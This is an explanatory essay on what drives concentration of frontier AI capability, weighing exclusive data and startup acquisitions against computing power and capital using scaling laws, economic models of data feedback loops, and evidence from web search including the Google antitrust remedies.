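# Data advantages and startup acquisitions as drivers of AI capability concentration

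## What it means for AI capability to be concentrated

Capability concentration is the degree to which the ability to build frontier models rests with a few organisations. A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached by a given date. In December 2026, the three highest-ranked publicly available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. A larger group of developers, many of them Chinese, was some months behind.

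This pattern has two common explanations. One is that the leading companies hold data that others cannot get, including text, recordings and usage records. The other is that large companies buy young firms that might have become their rivals, or hire away those firms' key people. To judge either explanation, a reader needs to know what goes into a frontier model and which of several quantities "concentration" refers to.

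### Inputs and costs

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, computers process trillions of words of text and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. In the second, post-training, developers train it further on example answers, ratings of the model's answers, and practice tasks such as programming problems, where a computer can check whether a solution works.

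Both stages use computing power, data, skilled people and capital. Computing power comes from tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, report that leading developers increased the computing power used for frontier models by a factor of about 4.1 a year over fifteen years. Spending on it grew more slowly, about threefold a year, because chips became cheaper. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one.

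AI developers start with training data from the public web. Korinek and Vipra expected good public text to run short soon, which would raise the value of proprietary data, which one organisation holds and can keep others from using. AI experts are scarce because their expertise takes years to acquire, and they prefer employers with plenty of chips, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leading companies. Developers need capital to pay for data, staff and chips. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

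A developer can partly substitute one input for another. Good engineers reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and synthetic data, which models generate for training, in effect replaces collected data with computing power. Any claim that a particular input is indispensable has to account for such substitution.

Developers incur most of the cost of a model before they have any customers. If training costs F, each unit of use costs c, and customers buy q units, the average cost of a unit is F/q + c. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each unit of use costs $1. A developer that sells one billion units has an average cost of $2. One that sells ten billion has an average cost of $1.10, and could break even at a price that loses its smaller rival 90 cents on every unit. Economists call this fall in average cost economies of scale. The extreme case is a natural monopoly, a market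 that one producer can serve at lower cost than several could. A general-purpose model also has economies of scope, since the same training run can serve law firms, hospitals and programmers.

The number of developers such a market can support depends on its size relative to the cost of staying at the frontier. Suppose that each year customers yield $12 billion in revenue above running costs, and each developer spends $3 billion to stay at the frontier. If they share the market equally, four can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples and the market doesn't grow, only one can, but if both triple, there is still room for four. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or the size of the market will rise faster.

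In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) studied a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead and found a strong tendency towards natural monopoly. Fourteen months later, they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4, and observers reported prices that barely covered running costs. They still gave high fixed costs as a reason to expect concentration later. Evidently, such costs can coexist with fierce competition as long as investors are willing to fund several contenders.

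### Sales, capability and the size of the lead

Capability concentration describes how few organisations could build a model close to the best. It is easy to confuse with sales concentration, which describes how customers' spending is divided among sellers, and with the size of the lead, which is the gap in test scores or months between the best developer and the next.

Concentration in the market and concentration in capability can move separately. By the figures that Korinek and Vipra use, OpenAI took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30 per cent, and Google DeepMind took 7 per cent. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories past GPT-4. OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue then, but its lead in capability had become small. In blind comparisons by users, its top model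 scored 37 points above Google's on a chess-style rating scale, which means it had a 55.3 per cent chance of giving the answer users preferred.

Leads have also become shorter. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's composite capability index for about a year, and that no later model has held the position for much more than three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. This turnover is good evidence against a runaway leader, but it does little to rule out concentration, because two or three companies alternating in first place would produce the same record.

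Competition economists usually summarise sales with the Herfindahl index: square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent,

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the two smallest firms merge and keep their customers, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. The increase of 400 is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, 2 × 20 × 10. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. The merger lowers that number from about 3.3 to about 2.9.

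The index depends only on shares of sales, so it doesn't reflect what the firms can build. If the firm with 10 per cent of sales has the best model by a wide margin, the index is still 3,000. If that firm merely resells another company's model, the merger still adds 400 points, even though the number of capable developers stays the same. The index works poorly for an AI startup with a first-rate research team and no sales. If the market leader buys it, the index rises by 2 × 40 × 0, which is zero, although one of very few organisations able to build a frontier model has disappeared. The index also omits free models. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta's Llama, which anyone could download, earned no revenue and therefore had no market share.

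### Counting developers by how far behind they are

A more useful measure counts the developers whose lag is under a chosen limit, such as three or six months. A developer's lag is the time since any model first reached the score that the developer's best model gets on some broad set of tests. The smaller the count, the more concentrated the capability.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach today's best. The forward-looking gap can only be forecast, and it can differ a good deal from the measured lag. For example, a developer with few chips might match the leader's September model in December and then need a year to match the leader's December model.

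Counting AI companies also requires judging how independent they are, since a simple count treats them all as separate. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent, has invested in Anthropic. A follower that trains its model on a leader's outputs (distillation) also depends on that leader, and would presumably fall further behind if the leader stopped this.

Most such comparisons now rely on scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), whose Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led when the current version of the index appeared on 27 October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the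 Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

The best-documented figures for the followers concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a companion index, from the same testing firm, that keeps a constant scale over time. On 3 December the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lags of this size are not new, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its own. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi's was 64 days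 when its weights came out on 4 November, and the 29 days from then to 3 December account for the rest.

By a rough count from these numbers, at least three developers qualify under a 60-day limit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Google qualify because their November models score above the model that led the index on 28 October. A 100-day limit adds Moonshot, and a 180-day limit adds Amazon. These counts are minimums, since other companies may also qualify. The count depends heavily on the limit, so anyone who reports that "three companies" or "a dozen companies" are at the frontier has chosen a limit, perhaps without noticing.

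The choice of test matters at least as much. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed. More than half of the new index is based on private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot train on, so the older tests may have overstated the trailing models' abilities. The gap may also have grown simply because the new tests are harder. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score on one of the nine tests, which measures work in a computer terminal, but scored 37 per cent on a set of expert-level questions, against the leader's 68.

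Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag for October 2026 in its title. Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of four months in general capability from January to May. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier open-weight model from the summer and found it four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the models it had measured before. These estimates rest on different models and tests, so the small differences between them deserve little weight. Raschka's lags for 3 December were about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Ergo.

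Public rankings leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, a competitor that appears to be three months behind is actually five months behind. Gemini 4 Carbon topped the index while Google was offering it only to selected users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited release in April 2026 because of its ability to attack software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model with comparable skills existed within five months, so the limited release delayed wider access to those skills only briefly.

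In all the open-weight figures, a short lag means that outsiders can soon use a capability, not that they could have built it or could build the next one. A university that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has a strong model but is no closer to being a frontier developer.

### The argument under test

With the terms fixed, the usual story about data and acquisitions can be written as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

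1. Some data are exclusive, hard to replace, and decisive for performance at the frontier.
2. Acquisitions move capability to incumbents or remove potential rivals.
3. New entry, imitation and the movement of staff between companies do not offset these effects.
4. Therefore capability concentrates in few organisations.

The first premise holds only if a company's data is exclusive, hard to replace, and important to the final result. An exclusive archive may still be replaceable if purchased or synthetic data would train an equally good model, and even an irreplaceable one may add little. The second premise is easier to satisfy, because a purchase can strengthen the buyer even when the target would never have become a rival. Data and acquisitions support the conclusion separately, so refuting one does not refute the other, but both depend on the third premise, that these advantages are larger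 than the forces that offset them. The lags above matter here because imitation that closes a gap within months offsets much of an advantage, though not necessarily all of it.

Even if capability is concentrated, data and acquisitions may not be the reason. Computing power and capital are strong alternative explanations. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A gap of that size might account for the lags by itself. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates that the computing power needed to match a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reproduce the leader's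 result after roughly seven to ten months. The estimated lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity is based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

The match is rough and is weak evidence. Company spending on computing power includes the cost of serving customers, the estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025, and the falling requirement may already reflect what followers learn from leaders. Still, a chip shortage could produce a lag of about the observed length even without exclusive data or acquisitions.

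Concentration may also be a cause of startup acquisitions, not only a result. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising training costs helped bring about the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over much of the staff or technology of the startups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. If those startups could no longer afford to train frontier models, the deals were partly a result of concentration that capital had already caused. The effect of data is also hard to separate from that of capital, since the companies with the most private data also tend to have the most money. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter, but xAI could also train on posts from X, formerly Twitter.

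## When exclusive data gives a lasting advantage

Economists call data non-rival because any number of developers can train on the same dataset at once without getting less out of it. Chips and engineers are rival, since a chip in use by one company is unavailable to others. Proprietary data are scarce because their holders exclude others by keeping the data on private servers, by contract, or by relying on copyright and privacy law.

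Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, so its owner has a reason to sell it to everyone. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a law-journal article from the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Abbott and Marar expect data owners to sell to large and small firms alike for this reason. But an exclusive sale sometimes pays better. Suppose a medical archive would improve the products of three competing developers. If all three buy it, competition passes most of the benefit on to customers, and each developer might pay $20 million. If only one buys it, that developer can charge more than its rivals and might pay $100 million, so the owner would earn more than the $60 million from selling to all three. A developer that gathered its own data faces the same choice and will often keep the data exclusive.

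### Five conditions

Exclusivity alone does little. The economists Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, conclude that customer data make for a strong position only when they are proprietary, have few substitutes, add a lot of lasting value, and lead to improvements that rivals struggle to copy. Extended to any dataset, their test gives five conditions:

1. Rivals cannot get the data.
2. Rivals cannot get other data that would serve nearly as well.
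3. Having more of the data still improves the product noticeably.
4. The data stay useful for longer than rivals need to catch up.
5. Rivals cannot recover what the data taught by studying the product's outputs.

A company usually loses the protection if it fails even one of these conditions. VAAK, a Tokyo startup that detects shoplifting, trained its system on 100,000 hours of surveillance footage, but Hagiu and Wright point out that many other startups could obtain similar footage. Smart thermostats fail the third condition because they learn a household's preferences quickly, so a competitor needs only modest usage to do as well. Nest, which made the first one, now has several strong competitors. Software features that customers can see fail the fifth condition, because a rival can copy them without the usage records that inspired them. A call centre that uses its records to learn which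 staff should take difficult calls meets that condition, because outsiders can't observe the improvement.

Anyone can download Common Crawl, an archive that Abbott and Marar put at 50 billion web pages, so its size and durability give no developer a lead. A developer's method of filtering it may be secret, but staff who leave can take that know-how with them. Privacy law and physical possession keep hospital records exclusive. These records also go out of date slowly, since most diseases change less from year to year than software does, and they add a lot to existing training data because so little comparable text is public. Their exclusivity matters less when other hospitals hold similar records. Thousands of hospitals treat pneumonia, so a developer that one of them turns away can ask another, but it may have no alternative for a rare disease that only three clinics treat. A rival could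 also use the outputs of a model trained on such records to distil it, although this would probably recover common patterns better than rare ones. Even when a dataset meets every condition, the advantage belongs to the hospital at first, and a developer gains it only if the hospital agrees to deal with it alone.

The other useful comparison is between a news archive and live user corrections, such as programmers' edits to code an AI assistant has written. A publisher can withhold its archive, and old reporting remains a valid record of its time. But other outlets covered most of the same events, and the archive is a small addition to the trillions of words a large developer already has. Corrections have fewer substitutes and higher marginal value, because they are concentrated on the current model's mistakes and cover a range of real work that would be expensive to imitate with paid testers.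 They are less durable, because a correction is worth little if the next model no longer makes the error. The provider's advantage therefore depends on a continuing flow of corrections and lasts only as long as the users stay. Both datasets are vulnerable on the fifth condition, because facts from the archive and improvements from the corrections appear in the model's answers, which competitors can use for distillation.

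### How fast the value of more data falls

Scaling laws put numbers on the third condition. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's size and training data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The best known dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one to more than 400 models. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they then built:

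L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

With 10 trillion tokens, the data term is 410.7 divided by (10^13)^0.28, or about 0.0941. With 20 trillion it is about 0.0775. A tenfold increase in data multiplies the term by 10^−0.28, which is about 0.52, wherever the developer starts. The proportional cut is always the same, and the absolute gain is largest where data are scarce:

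| Training tokens | Data term | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.651 | |
| 100 billion | 0.342 | 0.309 |
| 1 trillion | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0.085 |
| 100 trillion | 0.049 | 0.045 |

Suppose a publisher offers an archive of one trillion tokens. By this formula, adding it lowers the loss of a developer that already has one trillion tokens by about 0.032, and that of a developer with ten trillion by about 0.0025, a thirteenth as much. Bulk text is therefore most valuable to developers that have the least of it, so it is a poor way to protect a leader's advantage. The computing power for a training run is also roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling the data for a model of a given size doubles the cost of training.

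*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs, reconstructed from a published chart, and got B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print had made the fit worse. With the new values, going from 10 to 20 trillion tokens lowers the data term from about 0.037 to 0.028, half the gain that the 2022 values imply. The 2022 advice to increase model size and data together held up, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it.

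Neither set of values is very reliable at 10 trillion tokens, because the original runs used at most 500 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the difference in computing power between the fitted and predicted runs grew. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of runs and, for each, found versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. These versions gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The constant proportional cut follows from the shape of the formula, but the absolute figures are only illustrations.

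The formula also counts every token as equal, which leaves out a good deal that matters for exclusive data. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean, representative data and lower for corrupted or repetitive data. They change the data term to B/(D^b × Q^g), where g measures how much quality matters. In this version, better data has the same effect as more ordinary data. When they trained translation and language models on text with controlled amounts of added noise, loss rose predictably as quality fell.

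The formula also omits post-training. It describes only how well a model predicts text after pretraining, so it misses most of the benefit of user corrections and expert examples. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a thousand radiology reports would hardly change it, though they might determine whether the model can read a scan. Hagiu and Wright make a related point about driver-assistance systems, where a moderate amount of driving data may bring accuracy to 90 per cent, but most of the economic value comes from the last few points, because the remaining errors kill people. In such a market, each additional batch of data can improve accuracy much less than the one before but add more economic value.

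### The data feedback loop

Users generate data that can improve a product, and the better product can then draw more users. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) model when this feedback loop keeps a newcomer out. An incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in every period. Each product has a basic value plus an extra value f(n), which comes from what the firm learned in n earlier periods of serving customers and has a ceiling. Both firms set prices, and either may sell below cost to gain data that will improve its product later.

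The entrant wins if its basic product is better than the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(n_I + j) − f_E(n_E + j)],

where I and E mark the incumbent and the entrant, the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms and customers give to the next period relative to this one. In words, Δ is the incumbent's average advantage from learning over the whole future, with later periods counting for less. It compares what the incumbent would offer if it kept all the customers from now on with what the entrant would offer if it took them all.

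Suppose each period of sales adds 1 unit of value up to a ceiling of 5, the incumbent is at the ceiling, the entrant has no data, and δ is 0.9. The incumbent's data makes its product 5 units better today, but Δ is only 1.31 because the entrant would catch up within five periods and can afford to cut its price until then. If the first period of sales adds 4 units and the second adds 1, Δ falls to 0.59. If the entrant has a better algorithm that keeps learning up to a ceiling of 8, Δ is −0.13, and the entrant wins with an equally good basic product despite starting with no data.

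So an incumbent's stock of data matters less than the shape of the two learning curves, but only if the entrant can pay for its early losses. When Hagiu and Wright fix all prices at zero, which rules out subsidies, customers consider only current quality. The entrant in the example then needs a basic product that is 5 units better. Free services come close to this case. An entrant without patient investors is in much the same position even in a paid market, so a shortage of capital can look like a data advantage.

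The zero-price result applies to learning across users, in which data from each customer improve the product for all of them. For example, data from each driver's phone improve Google Maps' traffic forecasts for everyone. In learning within one user's account, a product such as a thermostat or assistant adapts to one person, and the data do not improve it for anyone else. In the model, the entrant needs the same Δ in both cases when firms are free to set prices, but the reasons and effects differ.

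When a product learns across users, each period of sales makes the leader's product more attractive to every customer, including new ones. This shuts out an entrant if more data would still improve the product at the leader's level of usage, no other source of similar data exists, and the entrant cannot fund a period of losses. When a product learns within an account, each customer faces a switching cost that grows with their history. This helps the incumbent keep existing customers but does not help it win new ones, so it shuts out an entrant only where few customers are new or willing to start again. Winning is also less profitable for the incumbent than with learning across users, because customers who think ahead know that staying will weaken their alternatives later and demand a lower price in return.

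Firms are hardest to dislodge when they learn both from each user's history and across users. A customer with a long history in one product will find it hard to leave, so they care which product will keep improving through other people's use. Customers therefore have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose. If they expect that to be the incumbent, it can win even when the entrant would serve them better. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, although switching to Bing is free. The two forms of learning may also strengthen each other. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in Yahoo search records that more data on each user made learning across users more efficient.

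In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) describes two ways chatbots can improve by learning from their users. Ratings, edits and choices between two answers can improve the general model. A version customised for one company also improves as its employees use it, but if the provider keeps that learning separate from the general model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Enterprise, the only resulting advantage is a switching cost. Hagiu considers data advantages easier to get around than ordinary network effects, such as those of Airbnb or Instagram, because a rival can buy data more easily than users and because unique customer data are rare.

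In the model, forcing the incumbent to share its data can leave customers worse off. An entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer low prices now to collect its own, so the incumbent can charge more. This happens when the entrant's basic product is considerably better than the incumbent's, but not by enough to win without the shared data. If the entrant is weaker than that, sharing helps customers.

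### Bottleneck or ordinary cost

Diminishing returns suggest that data should matter less and less to the leaders. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, a working paper from economists at ShanghaiTech and Arizona State universities, argue that good data matter more the higher a developer aims. They measure capability z as the share of tasks a model can solve and assume that

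1 − z = 1/(C + 1)^Q,

where C is computing power and Q, which in this case can be any positive number, is the quality of the data. The computing power needed to reach a target is then (1 − z)^(−1/Q) − 1. Take ordinary data with Q = 1 and better data with Q = 2:

| Share of tasks solved | Computing power, ordinary data | Computing power, better data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
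| 50% | 1 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 31 | 33 |

When a developer's capability target is low, better data save about half the computing power, and the developer can buy more chips instead. Near the highest achievable capability, ordinary data become so inefficient that the price a developer would pay for better data rises without limit. He and colleagues also explain why developers would aim that high. In their model, workers less skilled than both of two competing AI systems choose the one that offers more capability for the price, so a small lead is enough to capture that whole market.

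Even on these assumptions, a data bottleneck does not by itself protect a developer's lead, because the sellers in the model are outside parties and a rival can buy the same dataset unless the licence is exclusive. The sellers are also in a weak position because developers, unlike them, can measure a dataset's worth with small training runs, so developers can pick out good datasets that are underpriced. Concentration in the paper comes mainly from competition for customers, and expensive data add to the cost of competing.

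Abbott and Marar, by contrast, treat the price of data as a capital cost like any other, which an entrant with a good plan can finance. They argue that entrants can collect public text, use open datasets, buy licences or generate synthetic data, and that once a developer has enough suitable data, a better algorithm or a more pleasant product is worth more than additional data. They acknowledge that synthetic data cannot fully replace real data and that relying on it too heavily can degrade a model.

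Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a barrier. Abbott and Marar call an entry cost a barrier only if it holds back entrants in a way that leaves consumers worse off than they would be under the policy meant to remove it. A market with three capable developers could have no barriers by this definition and still have a high concentration of capability.

The substantive disagreement is whether ordinary data, with more computing power and better engineering, can still stand in for the best data at the highest levels of capability. Abbott and Marar assume it can, while He and colleagues assume it can't at any reasonable cost and build this in by making quality an exponent. If better data instead counted as, say, twice as much ordinary data, the ratio in the table would be 2 in every row, and a rival could always make up for worse data by spending twice as much.

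The scaling research that He and colleagues cite gives little support for the claim that data quality changes the exponent. The 2022 formula has no term for quality, and the formula that Subramanyam and colleagues propose treats quality as a multiplier. They also cite earlier work on machine translation in which moderate noise shifted the curve without changing its exponent. For cleaner and dirtier versions of similar text, this evidence favors the Mercatus side.

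But those experiments degraded text by adding noise, and the data that companies guard most closely are often of a different kind from anything on the web. The results of a drug company's unpublished trials, for example, do not appear in any amount of public text. For tasks that depend on such information, data can be a bottleneck whatever the right formula is. Abbott and Marar's own argument that the right kind of data matters more than volume supports this. They note that a face-recognition system for a large American city will be more accurate if it learns from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one race or sex. If a single company held the only varied set, its competitors could not match its accuracy by collecting more faces of one race or sex.

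## Evidence from search engines and earlier AI firms

Economists have measured the value of exclusive data most thoroughly in web search. A search engine records each query and the link the user then clicks. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first link and choose the third, the engine can move the third link up for the next person. Google keeps these records to itself, its users add to them every day, and it has about 90 per cent of the world search market. If a data feedback loop protects any incumbent, it should protect Google.

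### How much results improve with past searches

The usual measure of search quality is the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top link. Schäfer and Sapi used Yahoo's records to track how this rate changed as searches for the same query accumulated. It rose by 3 to 5 percentage points as the number of past searches went from 1 to 5,000, according to a comparison in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). Because the data did not come from an experiment, other changes over the same period could account for part of the rise.

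Allcott and colleagues tried to remove such changes from the records of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They sampled 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of in the preceding year and followed each one for the next year. Popular queries are often easy, such as "facebook.com", so they compared each query only with its own earlier results. The people searching for a query can also change over time. When a news story breaks, the first searchers want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date and so click less. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in clicks that they could predict from a change in Bing's top link. This works if more data about a query affect clicks only by changing which links Bing shows and in what order.

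The curve fitted to the Bing data is nearly logarithmic, so each doubling of past searches for a phrase raises the click-through rate by about the same amount. The first thousand searches add about 4.7 points and the next thousand about 0.6. Between 1 and 5,000 searches, the curve rises 6.1 points, somewhat more than at Yahoo. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), which used records from two large search engines, found a gain of about 2 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, compared with 1.5 on the Bing curve. The methods differ, but all three studies find gains of a few points and diminishing returns.

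In these studies, the engine's software could improve while its data grew. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues held the software fixed in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, and sampled 5,000 queries that its German users made during one week in April 2020. Cliqz produced results for each query using twelve amounts of data, from all it had down to a thousandth of that. Human assessors then rated the top five links for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced which list.

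For common queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's own results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for common ones.

Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because a search engine with less data would also have a less well-trained algorithm. But their method of simulating smaller datasets probably exaggerates the effect of a small cut on rare queries. They scaled down the number of recorded clicks on each link and rounded down, so a link with a single click lost it as soon as the data fell to 90 per cent. The experiment was also limited to the data Cliqz had, so it can't show whether more data would have brought Cliqz up to Google's level. Cliqz announced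 soon afterwards that it was closing.

### Why rare queries matter most

Almost every rare query is unimportant by itself, but together they make up most of what people search for. In the Cliqz sample, the least common three-quarters of queries produced over half of all searches:

| Queries, from most to least common | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
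| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Klein and colleagues count the last two groups, which together make up 74 per cent of searches, as rare. The figure depends on sample size, since a query that a small search engine receives once a week may reach Google hundreds of times. On Bing, which is much larger than such an engine, queries made fewer than 100 times in a year accounted for 38.7 per cent of searches.

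Diminishing returns to data protect a small search engine less than they seem to. Returns diminish quickly for any one query, so a small engine soon learns which link to show for a popular phrase. But a larger engine's users also search for phrases that the small engine has hardly seen, and for those, more data would still improve its results considerably. People also tend to use one search engine for everything, so an entrant can't easily win them over by matching Google only on common queries.

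A small engine can try to borrow the leader's data instead. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, by Lei, Chen and Sen, reports an experiment with a Chinese search engine that used the market leader's autocomplete service to help suggest queries. The experiment covered more than 2.3 million users over 108 days and cut off the service for some of them at random, which reduced their clicks on search suggestions by 4.6 per cent. The sample is very large, but the result applies to suggestions, not search results, and the effect may reflect the leader's algorithms as well as its data.

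### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues used their curve to estimate that Google's click and query data would raise the click-through rate on Bing's top link from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, or 13 more clicks per thousand searches. In their simulation of a rule forcing Google to share the data, Google's share of American desktop searches on the two engines stayed at 88.9 per cent, and the average user gained a cent a year.

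The market share hardly moves because Bing's results improve only a little and users respond weakly to better results. The evidence on users comes from a field experiment with 2,354 people who installed a browser extension. Some Google users received $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group the extension reversed the order of Bing's links. Reversing the links lowered Bing's share by 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points.

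Familiarity mattered much more. When Allcott and colleagues simply asked Google users to choose a default search engine, 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. Of those who switched for the $10, 33 per cent chose to stay with Bing after the payment ended, many because it was better than they had expected. In the simulation, Bing's share rises from 11 to 24 per cent if all users pay attention, can switch at no cost and know how good both engines are. Giving Bing Google's data as well lowers Google's share by only another 0.1 percentage points.

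Allcott and colleagues call the data part of their study speculative. They fitted the curve to new queries and extended it to popular ones, and they left out any response by Google. The experiment covered only desktop computers. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation. The effect on market share stayed small even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their data allowed.

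These results seem to conflict with those of Klein and colleagues, who favour data sharing, but the two studies concern rivals of very different sizes. Bing already has enough users to do fairly well on rare queries, and it clearly beat Cliqz on these queries in the blind ratings. The same data could therefore add little to the second-largest search engine but determine whether a new one is usable. Klein and colleagues think sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient.

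### The Google search case

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine, and the contracts covered about half of all search queries in the United States.

Mehta takes a broader view of data than the economists do, because he looked at how Google obtained its data. In his remedies opinion of 2 September 2025 in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) described a cycle in which default contracts brought in queries, the queries improved both results and advertising, and the extra revenue paid for the next contracts. Americans entered nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Of 3.7 million different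 phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing. This count gives equal weight to a phrase typed by one person and a phrase typed by a million, so Bing's share of actual searches must have been far larger than its share of phrases.

Mehta concluded that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's data advantage. He did not calculate how much of the advantage they explained, and he held that the law did not require him to. He also credited Google's engineers and its better product, and noted that Microsoft had missed the shift to mobile phones. The findings are good evidence that Google's data are exclusive and useful, but they do not show how much the data are worth.

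The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued on 5 December, requires Google to share two kinds of data with approved rivals. The first is a list of the web pages in Google's index, with the dates Google first saw and last visited each page and a spam score. The second is the user data behind two of Google's systems: Glue, which FindLaw describes as a log of how people interact with search results, and RankEmbed, which helps rank those results. Google must provide the user data at least twice during the judgment's six-year term, at marginal cost and with privacy protections. It does not have to share its algorithms or ranking signals. Rivals can also license Google's search results for five years, for up to 40 per cent of their American queries in the first year and a declining share after that.

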